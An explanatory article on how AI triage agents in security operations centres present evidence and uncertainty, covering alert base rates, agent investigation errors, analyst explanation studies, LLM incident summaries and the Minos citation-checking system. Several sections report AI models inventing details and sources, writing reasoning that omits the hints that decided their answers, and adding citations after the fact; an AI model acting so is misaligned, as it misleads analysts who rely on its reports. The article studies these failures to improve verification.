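# How AI agents show security analysts the evidence and uncertainty behind their recommendations

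## Alerts, investigations and the report an agent hands over

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack and decides how to respond. Its main tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs from servers, laptops, networks and login services, together with the alerts that detection software raises about them. AI agents, which are large language models that can run searches and use other tools by themselves, now do part of the team's work. An agent investigates an alert and gives an analyst a report with a conclusion and a suggested next step.

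SOCs have adopted AI tools faster than they have set rules for using them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), the annual survey by the security training institute SANS, found that 79% of respondents used some AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% had built one into a defined workflow. Crowley sees this gap as creating a risk of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

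### Why most alerts are harmless

An alert starts with a detection rule, which is a standing search that runs over every new log record. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces a typical rule, which fires whenever someone runs the Windows program certutil.exe with the option that encodes a file as plain text. Data thieves use that option to disguise the files they steal. Administrators use it too, and the rule's notes include a warning that legitimate use will set it off.

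Analysts call such a case a benign trigger, meaning that the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate reason. The SOC staff questioned for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

The other cause is that harmless events vastly outnumber attack events. Suppose a company logs ten million events a day, 100 of which belong to an attack, and its rules flag 99% of the attack events and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. The rules then raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about 99 alerts in 100 are false even though the rules are rarely wrong about any single event. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists this base-rate effect among the main drivers of alert fatigue, in which constant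 false alarms wear analysts down.

SOCs seldom share their data, so real proportions are hard to find. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of network alerts, 115 million in all, from the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing centre. Between 24,000 and 134,000 arrived each day. About 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were related to a successful attack, and the number of successful attacks was smaller still, since one break-in through a database server in 2021 set off more than 1,000 alerts. These figures come from one SOC with an unusually open research network, so the exact percentages will not apply to a bank, but successful attacks probably account for a tiny share of alerts there too.

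### What happens to a dismissed alert

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to dismiss it as harmless or escalate it for further investigation. Front-line ("tier 1") analysts usually make this decision, and more specialised colleagues handle the alerts they escalate. The verdict is the conclusion on an alert, such as malicious, benign or undetermined. A missed attack, or false negative, occurs when an analyst or an agent judges an attack-related alert benign.

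A wrong escalation wastes a colleague's time, but the colleague will probably notice the mistake. A wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, and the attack goes on, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

Analysts rarely recheck alerts because they hardly have time to investigate them once. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), which SANS published and the vendor TandemTrace sponsored, reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts are never investigated. It also estimates that giving 4,500 daily alerts ten minutes each would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. This figure comes from multiplication rather than measurement, but it shows the scale of the workload.

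Dismissing an alert can also suppress later ones. When a rule keeps firing on the same harmless activity, someone often adds an exclusion, a condition that stops the rule from firing. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules, and found that exclusions were added 1,642 times and removed 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. In 2021, for example, a maintainer excluded one Windows program from a rule that detects password theft, so the rule no longer fired when that program read the memory where Windows keeps login credentials.

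Of the exclusions based on a file path, 64.1% would also cover an attacker with no special privileges who picks the right file name, though each exclusion may have made sense when it was written. Individual SOCs may keep tidier exclusions than a shared public collection does. Where they don't, an exclusion based on a mistaken "benign" verdict can suppress the alerts that would have revealed the mistake.

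### How an agent investigates

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model observes the current state, reasons about it, takes an action, and reasons about the result before picking the next action. As an example of where this can go wrong, suppose the certutil rule fires at two in the morning on a finance department laptop.

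The agent reads the alert record, which gives the rule, the machine, the user account and the time, and then chooses a query. In the test environment that Tsegai and colleagues built, an agent could retrieve other alerts by rule, machine and time window, search for a user name or network address, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. For the finance laptop, a sensible first query would cover everything the account did there in the hours before the alert. Errors can first enter at this step. The agent may mistype the machine's name, mix up time zones, or search only ten minutes of activity when the intruder arrived the day before.

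The agent may then misread the result. It can mistake a failed login for a successful one, or read too much into a search that returns nothing. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert, although it shows only that one particular search found no records.

The agent repeats these steps until it judges that it has enough evidence or uses up its allowance of queries. A fluent, page-long report may rest on only one or two searches. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, built a system in which one agent decides what type of investigation the alert needs, others run the searches for that type, and a last one writes the report. CORTEX made an average of 3.1 tool calls per alert and took a median of 152 seconds, compared with 1.3 calls and 45 seconds for a single agent with the same tools.

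The agent then hands over a report. CORTEX uses a fixed format with a verdict of actionable or non-actionable, a short rationale, and the users, addresses and files involved. A non-actionable alert also gets one of four labels: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data, or "undetermined" if the evidence is insufficient.

Two more errors can enter when the agent writes the report, and they look similar to a reader. The first is an invented detail that no query returned. For example, the report on the finance laptop might mention an approved maintenance request that does not exist. The second is an unsupported conclusion, where every detail is real but the verdict does not follow from them. The report might explain the certutil activity by citing the laptop's nightly backup, which does run but does not use certutil.

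The recommendation can be wrong even if the verdict is right. If an intruder controls the laptop, resetting the employee's password leaves the intruder's program running, and immediately wiping the disk destroys the evidence of what the intruder took.

Errors of these kinds are common enough to matter. On actionable alerts, CORTEX reached an F1 score of 0.78 and the single agent with tools reached 0.66, where a score of 1 would mean finding every such alert and raising no false ones. A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the investigation was sound. Nie and colleagues note that success at a task does not show that an agent used its evidence faithfully or kept within its permissions. They reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents whose behaviour people can audit.

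### Two things called explanation

An analyst who wants to catch a wrong report needs an explanation of it, and people use that word for two different things.

The first is a justification, meaning evidence-based reasons for believing the verdict. For example, if the agent writes "The account logged in from a new country at 01:52 and ran certutil at 02:00", an analyst can look for both events in the SIEM. The second is an explanation of what inside the model made it produce the word "malicious", which the SIEM doesn't record.

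Designers make justifications checkable through grounding, which ties what a model writes to evidence supplied to it rather than to what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, software searches a document collection and gives the model the results before it writes. Each claim can then point to an evidence record, a stored item such as a log line, a query result or a passage of a threat report. An existence check tests whether the cited item exists and was available to the agent, which would expose the made-up maintenance request. A support check tests whether the item supports the claim, which would expose the irrelevant backup.

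Models also produce text that looks like an account of their process. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues against reading those steps as a transcript of the model's thinking without further verification. It calls written reasoning faithful only if it identifies the causally important factors behind the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, and it collects experiments in which written reasoning fails that test.

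In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. Models then favoured that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying digits. These models are all old now and the percentages may have changed, but the experiments still show that a convincing chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

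*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this reading, arguing that written reasoning is a compressed version of the model's actual reasoning, so a missing hint may show that the text is incomplete rather than false. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they do not require a model to write down every internal step. The dispute matters little to an analyst, because an account that omits the deciding factor is a poor guide to the model's process either way. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the text can be a valid path to the answer without being the path the computation took.

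In triage, a valid justification is useful even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its verdict. For example, if the logs show that an approved script ran the certutil command, dismissing the alert is sound. A perfect account of the model's process might only reveal a lucky guess. From here on, "explanation" means justification from evidence. A model that leaves out what influenced its verdict can still leave out records that count against that verdict, and checking the records it cited won't reveal them.

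### The cost of checking

Whether an agent helps depends largely on how much time and effort analysts spend checking its reports. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, reports that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, with a median of about 45. For an alert that takes 45 minutes to investigate, an agent saves time only if the analyst can check its report in less than that.

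In practice the check has to be quicker than that, because some reports will fail it and the analyst must then do the investigation anyway. Let *c* be the time to check a report, *i* the time to investigate the alert from scratch, and *r* the share of reports that the analyst has to redo. The agent saves time only if *c* + *r* × *i* is less than *i*, which means that *c* must be less than (1 − *r*) × *i*. If one report in five needs redoing, the limit for a 45-minute alert is 36 minutes. For an alert that would only ever have got ten minutes of attention, it is eight. (This counts hours only. A slow check that catches an attack may be well worth it.)

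Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong and that the person could have caught. Much of the research on it comes from outside security. The experiments summarised in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) suggest that people rely on an AI more when checking takes more effort, and that explanations can raise reliance whether or not the AI is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) turns this into a design rule: "Verification must be cheaper than uncritical acceptance." Taken literally, the rule is impossible to meet, because clicking "accept" takes almost no effort. It makes sense only if the reviewer also feels the consequences of being wrong, and the studies behind it did find that people engaged more when those consequences were more salient. This is a problem for a SOC, because an analyst who closes an alert about a real attack may never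 learn of the mistake.

The form of the supporting material also affects how well people check an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: the document alone, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking more efficient, but explanations also led people to rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting the wrong ones. Passages were the better compromise for simple checks, while giving people the whole document may support higher accuracy on complex ones. *VArify* (2026) notes, however, that citations can leave the user with a lot to read.

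Analysts can also save effort by checking fewer reports. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all of a tool's output when it gave no confidence signal, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. This saving depends on calibration, or how closely the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Having the tool also verify its own work lowered the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long, and was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit.

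## How well analysts and language models explain incidents in prose

An agent's report replaces one that an analyst would have written, but few researchers have tested how well analysts explain their own verdicts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) reviewed 257 documents and found only one earlier study in which working SOC analysts had to triage alerts and justify their decisions. That study had four participants, who picked their justifications from a prepared list.

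### How analysts justify their verdicts

Moosmann and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025 with 12 full-time analysts at one SOC in German-speaking Europe. They built six cases from alarms the SOC had received some weeks before. Two were real threats: a machine trying to contact an attacker's control server, and a malicious script on an employee's computer. The other four were a scheduled vulnerability scan, permitted traffic from software developers, Windows testing its internet connection, and a Wi-Fi fault. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases, but could not use AI or ask a colleague. They marked each alarm as true or false and wrote down why.

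They got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%. Only 22 of those came with a correct explanation, which is 31% of all decisions and 37% of the correct ones. Another 35 correct verdicts had a wrong or vague explanation, and three had none. (The paper's abstract gives 39%, apparently because it leaves out the blank answers.)

Three reviewers, one with access to the SOC's internal information, graded the explanations. They asked whether each explanation showed why the alarm was true or false, and whether it would help another analyst. An explanation usually passed if it did either, but never if the verdict was wrong. Short answers could pass. "Nessus scan" passed as an explanation of the vulnerability scan because it named the program that caused the alarm. "Suspected Botnet" failed because it only repeated the name of the alert.

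Grading explanations involves judgement, and the reviewers initially agreed on 82% of their codes. Only one analyst's explanation of the developer traffic was marked correct, with the words "developer test". One reviewer had marked it wrong for being vague, but the reviewer who knew the SOC accepted it. The right verdict on the Windows connection test is also unclear. The paper lists it as a false alarm, but adds in a footnote that the machine should never have sent such traffic and that the alarm was a true one. If the footnote is right, the number of correct verdicts falls from 60 to 54.

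With only 12 participants, the percentages are rough. If all 72 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 31% would run from about 21% to 42%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 12 people answered every question and the researchers picked the cases by hand. The results also depend heavily on the mix of cases. Eight analysts correctly explained the vulnerability scan, and without that case the share of correct explanations would be about a quarter. The study is good evidence that analysts in this SOC, under time pressure, often reached the right verdict but gave poor reasons for it. It doesn't establish how often this happens elsewhere, and Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that it does.

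The researchers suspect that the analysts relied on intuition, but acknowledge that some may have known the reason and worded it badly because they had little practice writing explanations. Several analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the SOC's database of machines. The best performers compared several log fields with that database. Confidence and experience did not reliably predict performance, and one participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons.

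So an agent doesn't have to write very well to match these analysts' answers. If it cites the log entry behind its verdict, and the entry is real and supports the verdict, its report would be more useful to the next analyst than most of these answers were.

### What junior analysts leave out

Some explanations are poor because the analyst never looked at the relevant evidence. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) studied what five junior analysts at a commercial SOC looked at when investigating alerts. The analysts were interns from a master's programme with about three months' experience. Each investigated 80 alerts while talking through their thinking. There were 200 alerts, and two analysts investigated each one, for a total of 400 investigations. Real attacks were too rare to wait for, so the researchers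 replayed recorded traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's sensors, which produced 22 of the alerts.

Kersten and colleagues sorted what the analysts gathered into four types of evidence. Rule relevance covers what the detection rule looks for and whether it matters for the customer. Related alerts are earlier or surrounding alerts. Context is what the customer's machine was doing, and attack evidence covers the suspected attacker and any sign that the attack worked. The analysts looked at context in 97% of investigations, but at each of the other types in only about half (53%, 48% and 58%).

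Analysts often filled the gaps from memory. One said, "We have another SSH brute force, which happens quite often", meaning that someone was guessing passwords for a remote login. Analysts made many comments about how common an alert was, but the researchers saw only one case of anyone searching the SIEM to check.

Skipping evidence can be reasonable. If a machine requested pages from a suspicious website and every request failed with a "404" error, it hardly matters whether the site was malicious. Analysts gave a 404 as a direct reason for dismissal in 24 investigations. Dismissing an alert because it looks like the usual noise is riskier, since a real attack can look the same.

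The researchers then built a support tool, a panel above the list of alerts in the SIEM. When an analyst pins an alert to the panel, it shows four tabs, one for each type of evidence. The tool fills in details that are easy to retrieve and offers ready-made searches, such as one for how often the alert has fired before. The analyst ticks off each item, and a green circle marks each completed tab. Unlike an AI agent, the tool doesn't suggest a verdict.

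About a year after the first study, four other interns used the tool to investigate 18 of the original alerts. Each alert again went to two people, which gave 36 investigations. The table shows how often analysts gathered each type of evidence in the two studies.

| Type of evidence | Attack alerts, no tool (44) | Attack alerts, with tool (20) | Harmless alerts, no tool (356) | Harmless alerts, with tool (16) |
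|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule relevance | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Related alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
| Context | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Attack evidence | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |

Analysts also took fewer actions on attack alerts, with a median of 5.5 compared with 8 in the first study. Kersten and colleagues interpret this as faster work, although they counted actions rather than minutes. The tool did not reduce the number of actions on harmless alerts and may have slowed work on the simplest ones. One analyst, for example, had already established that no connection had succeeded but still researched the attacker's address.

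These results come from four people whom the researchers had asked to use the tool, and a panel with a box for related alerts will naturally prompt people to mention them. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many alerts the analysts classified correctly in either study, so we can't tell whether the extra evidence led to better verdicts. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, which Kersten and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect that it would. In that experiment, following the same four-part process raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, which would take an analyst from being right 60% of the time to about 80%.

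### Summaries written by a language model

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) compared incident summaries written by people with those written by language models. These summaries close an incident and inform affected staff, auditors and lawyers. The study involved 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, divided equally between cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing.

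The experiments ran from July to December 2024 and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model received each incident's ticket, which holds the investigators' notes, but not the summary that a human had written at the time. Its task was much easier than an agent's because it ran no searches and only had to condense what people had already found. The notes could still include outdated or contradictory statements.

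Fifteen of the analysts read tickets and chose between the human summary and the model's, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary 128 times and the model's 83 times. When they explained their choices, they mentioned that the model had left out important details in 73 of the 211 comparisons (35%) and had got facts wrong in 89 (42%). The model did worst on malware incidents, where they preferred the human summary 33 times and the model's nine times.

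Some of the model's errors were subtle, such as implying that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run and only the second had failed. The model also made claims that were not in the ticket, for example that a project's owner was working to improve security. Reviewers criticised the accuracy of human summaries only nine times, but in 87 comparisons they credited the model with including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

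The 35% and 42% are based on the reasons that reviewers chose to mention, and about four reviewers on average saw each incident, so the share of summaries that contained an error could be higher or lower. The prompt encouraged omissions by asking for two to three sentences without technical words or dates.

Kramer and colleagues then had 15 analysts write 142 summaries, 75 by editing a draft from the model and the rest from scratch. Those who edited drafts reported correcting facts, at least a little, in 44 of the 75 and adding details to 54. Two analysts new to the study each compared all 75 edited summaries with the original human-written ones. In these 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 116 times and the original 17 times, and rated the two about equal 17 times.

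Editing a draft saved analysts less time than Google had suggested. In a blog post, Google (2024) claimed that generative AI let its staff write incident summaries 51% faster and improved their quality. In the experiment, analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write from scratch, a saving of 19%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The analysts first had to read up on an unfamiliar incident, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

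All these figures describe one model and one prompt from 2024. Newer Gemini models were out by the time the paper appeared in August 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with any of them, so the error rates are best treated as historical. More recent work on general summarisation suggests that the problem persists. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used four automatic methods that split a summary into separate claims and check each against outside sources, and human summaries scored higher than models' by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. A 2023 study by Tam and colleagues had found the opposite, so the result may depend on how it is measured. Methods that check claims one by one also don't detect what a summary leaves out.

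### Why an omission is harder to notice than an error

In the earlier finance laptop example, an account logged in from a new country at 01:52 and ran certutil at 02:00. A summary might read, "The account ran certutil at 02:00. Administrators often use this program, and the antivirus software raised no alert." Every statement could be true, and an analyst who checked each one would find no error, but the summary omits the login that makes the activity suspicious.

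A reader can find factual errors in a summary by checking each statement against the ticket, which might take five or six lookups for a three-sentence summary. To find an omission, they have to read the ticket itself, decide which details matter and see which are missing, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. Existence checks and support checks don't find omissions, because both start from a stated claim.

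A summary can look complete while leaving out important details, as one of Kramer and colleagues' examples shows. The model's draft described an intrusion attempt on a cloud project and the staff's response, which was to shut down and delete the affected machine. The analyst who edited it added that the machine had been running the WannaCrypt malware, and that the attacker had probably got in through a weak administrator password on a remote-access service exposed to the internet. Without those details, a reader wouldn't know to look for the same weak password elsewhere. The study's reviewers were unusually well placed to notice such gaps because they had the ticket and a competing summary, whereas a lawyer or manager often gets only the summary.

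Measurements of how many omissions people catch come mostly from medicine, and they don't clearly show that readers are worse at spotting omissions than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed notes with planted mistakes and caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. In another study, by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions, which the 2026 paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. Readers seem to be bad at spotting both kinds of mistake. Designers can make errors easier to find by adding a citation to every claim, but this doesn't make omissions any easier to find.

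Software can search for omissions if it has a standard for what a summary should contain. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use. The detector learns which sentences of a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and lists any such sentences that a model's summary doesn't cover. Two physicians reviewed its output for 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed.

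A SOC with years of closed tickets could try the same thing, though it would work less well for new kinds of attack, where the important detail may not appear in any past summary. A simpler option is a fixed-format card, where a missing item leaves a visible blank.

### Why preference is not accuracy

The reviewers chose the summary they thought was better overall, which depends on readability, length and level of detail as well as accuracy. The 116 to 17 result therefore doesn't prove that people and models together write more accurate summaries.

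The first comparison shows that reviewers' preferences can be a poor guide to accuracy. For cryptocurrency mining, reviewers preferred the model's summary 22 times and the human one 21 times, but they mentioned factual problems with the model's summary in 18 of those 43 comparisons. For phishing, they preferred the model's summary 21 times and the human one 20 times, and mentioned factual problems 14 times. Readers may prefer a summary that contains a mistake because the other one is worse in some other way or because the mistake seems minor.

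The joint summaries also had advantages unrelated to the model. Analysts wrote the original summaries during their daily work, perhaps in a hurry, while the people who edited the drafts were in an experiment and had instructions on what a good summary should include. The fair comparison would have been with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions, but the final reviewers didn't judge those. Joint summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters compared with 264 for the originals, and reviewers may have liked the extra detail.

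No one counted the errors that remained after editing, either. In about a quarter of the drafts, analysts changed less than 1% of the text. Those drafts may have been good, or the analysts may have missed something. The same doubt arises whenever someone reuses an agent's draft with few changes. The analysts who edited the drafts were less impressed than the final reviewers. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought working from a draft gave better summaries, five thought writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference.

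SOCs are adopting these tools anyway. One practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) was testing language models for report writing and wasn't sure the quality would satisfy customers, but later told the researchers that the system was in production. SOCs also have little agreed guidance on how to judge the results. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) notes that earlier research on language models doesn't discuss the evaluation of SOC analysis reports in detail.

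A SOC that has a language model write its incident summaries may also lose a check on its investigations. One of the Google analysts valued writing summaries because it made them step back from the details, confirm that they had followed every lead and see whether the whole case made sense. An analyst who only corrects the wording of a draft can easily skip that step.

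## Citing retrieved documents: the Minos system

The Google reviewers could spot mistakes in a model's summary because they had the incident ticket next to it. Citations give other readers a similar chance because each one points from a statement to the text that should support it. *MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation system that uses citations. It retrieves documents about attackers' methods, labels each statement with the kind of source it came from, and runs a program to check the labels.

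### How Minos investigates an attack

Minos starts from one suspicious event and works backwards through a computer's logs to find how the attacker got in. It treats the logs as a graph whose points are things like programs and files. A link means that one acted on another, for example by starting a program or writing a file. In one test case, only 15 of the graph's 18.5 million links belonged to the attack.

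Several AI agents share the work. A planner decides where to look next, a second agent turns that decision into a database query, and a third keeps a running summary of the attack so far. Three more agents assess each event the query returns. A "prosecutor" argues that the event is malicious, a "defence attorney" argues that it is harmless, and a "judge" decides.

A log record alone rarely shows whether an action was malicious. An administrator who schedules a task through PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool, can leave the same record as an intruder doing so to keep a malicious program running. The agents also need to know how attackers behave, and what a model learned in training may be out of date. Minos therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give them relevant documents before they write.

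### How the retrieval works

The knowledge base has three parts. Threat reports describe real attacks, often with details such as the network addresses the attackers used. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker techniques, each with an identifier, such as T1566 for phishing. Log schemas explain what the fields in different systems' logs mean.

RAG software usually cuts documents into passages before searching them. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical length of 200 to 512 tokens, or very roughly 150 to 400 words. Short passages contain less irrelevant text, but longer ones are more likely to include the whole answer.

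Minos searches the passages in two ways. One is vector search, in which a model turns each passage into a list of numbers (3,072 of them in Minos), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then finds the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This can match "stole passwords" with "credential theft", although they share no words.

The other method, BM25, is a form of keyword search. A passage scores points for each query word it contains, and rare words earn more. In a common version of the formula, a word's weight is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)), where *N* is the number of passages and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 passages, a word that appears in 2,000 of them has a weight of 1.6, while a string that appears in only one has a weight of 8.8. (BM25 also adjusts for how often the word occurs in a passage and how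 long the passage is.)

Keyword search matters in security because investigators often need to find an exact string, such as a file hash. A hash is computed from a file's contents and used to identify the file. Vector search compares meaning, which hashes don't have, so it may treat two hashes that differ by one character as nearly the same even though they belong to different files.

Suppose the logs record that an unknown program, with a hash beginning 9c41e7, started certutil on the finance laptop. The agent searches for "program 9c41e7 used certutil to encode a file". The table gives invented scores for three passages under both methods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

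| Passage | Vector score | Keyword score | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat report on the program with hash 9c41e7 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| General article on encoding stolen files with certutil | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Threat report on a different program, with hash 9c41f7 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Vector search alone ranks the one report about this exact program last. In a large knowledge base, general articles about certutil could easily push it out of the results. Minos gives the two scores equal weight, which would put this report first, and passes the top three passages to the model.

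People who write threat reports often break up malicious addresses to prevent accidental clicks, and an exact keyword search will miss those addresses unless the software first restores them.

It isn't clear that an equal mix is best. Kartal and colleagues note that combining the two methods has often beaten using either alone. But when they searched for the best RAG design on six sets of Wikipedia questions, vector search did consistently well. Those questions probably involved few strings like file hashes. Wang and colleagues don't compare different mixes, so their choice is sensible but untested.

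### The citation rule and its effect on results

The prosecutor and the defence attorney must label every claim. "CTI", for cyber threat intelligence, marks a claim from a threat report, "MITRE" marks one from the ATT&CK catalogue, and "KNOWN" marks the model's own knowledge. A conventional program, rather than another language model, then checks the labels. It looks for each cited threat report in the list of retrieved sources and tests whether each MITRE identifier has the right format. It marks failed claims "SUSPECT" and sends the judge a summary along with the two arguments. Minos also saves the passages and the arguments so an analyst can review the assessment of any event.

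Wang and colleagues tested Minos on 14 simulated attacks from five public datasets, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured recall, the share of the attack's links that the system found, and precision, the share of reported links that belonged to the attack. Minos averaged 0.92 for recall and 0.64 for precision. A single GPT-5.2 agent with the same search tools scored 0.40 and 0.15. The best scores from two older statistical methods were 0.72 for recall and 0.24 for precision.

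The average attack had 24 links. Minos reported 35, and at a precision of 0.64, about 13 of those were harmless activity that an analyst would have to check. Each test started from an event the researchers knew was part of an attack, so the results don't show how Minos would handle false alarms, which are most of what a SOC sees.

The researchers then removed one component at a time.

| Version of Minos | Recall | Precision |
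|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Without threat reports | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Without MITRE ATT&CK | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Without log schemas | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Without the prosecutor and defence debate | 0.89 | 0.51 |

Threat reports and the ATT&CK catalogue both helped a great deal. Performance dropped only slightly without the log schemas, and that drop could be chance because most of the agents ran at settings that let their answers vary. The experiment is good evidence that retrieval helps, but it doesn't show whether the citation check improves the verdicts, because no version kept the documents and removed the check.

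### What the check can and cannot catch

For threat reports, Minos checks only that the cited report exists, not that it supports the claim. The table shows how Minos would handle four faulty claims about the finance laptop.

| Claim | Label | Result of the check | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Report A links this program to a gang of data thieves" | CTI | Suspect | The search never returned a Report A |
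| "According to Report B, only attackers encode files with certutil" | CTI | Passes | Report B also describes administrators doing it |
| "Encoding the file is an example of technique T1140" | MITRE | Passes | T1140 covers decoding files |
| "Someone is preparing to steal files from this laptop" | CTI | Passes | Report C describes an attack on another company |

Checking that cited sources exist is worthwhile because models do invent sources and the checks are easy to run. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web links that ten AI systems cited. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three models an 83-line program for testing links, the share of dead links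 in their answers fell from between 5% and 16% to less than 1%. These were 2025 models and newer ones may invent fewer links, but the remedy should still work.

Minos has an easier task than a link checker because a report is either on the list of retrieved passages or not. On the open web, Rao and colleagues' program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or required payment.

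As described, the test for MITRE identifiers checks only their format, so T9999 would probably pass even though the catalogue has no such technique. Looking each identifier up in the catalogue would fix this, but models also attach the wrong meaning to identifiers that do exist. In one example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model described T1556.004 as a way round a Windows permission prompt, when it is actually about tampering with logins on network devices. In another, a model reported the ID of a code change as the hash of a malicious file, which can look exactly the same. Printing each technique's official name next to its identifier would at least make the first of these mistakes easy to see.

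Models also struggle to choose the right technique, an error that a format check would not catch. In *Beyond Single Reports* (2026), all eight methods built on generative language models misclassified T1140 and T1190 (breaking in through a public-facing application). In an older trial in *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), GPT-4 received a threat report with its table of eight techniques removed. It returned 11 identifiers, only two of which had been in the table.

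A support check would catch the claim about Report B, because anyone who read the passage would see the mention of administrators. It might not catch the claim about Report C. If that report describes thieves who encoded files with certutil before stealing them, it fully supports the statement that thieves do this, but only the laptop's logs can show whether a thief did it on this laptop. None of the three labels points to a log record. To provide that evidence, an agent has to cite the results of its own queries.

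In one Minos test, general knowledge misled the investigation. The ATT&CK catalogue groups techniques by stage of attack, but Minos encountered a technique that belongs to several stages. It stopped too early and missed two of the attack's eight links, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the overlap between stages. The catalogue was correct, but it couldn't show which stage this attacker had reached.

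### Citations added after the decision

Even a citation that passes both checks may mislead the reader about how the model reached its answer. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and supplies a document that names Berlin. The model may read the answer in the document, or it may already know the answer and then look for a document to cite. The reader sees the same citation either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement.

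To look for post-rationalisation, researchers took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to cite sources. They added the phrases to documents the model had not cited and asked the same questions again. When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant to the question, and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

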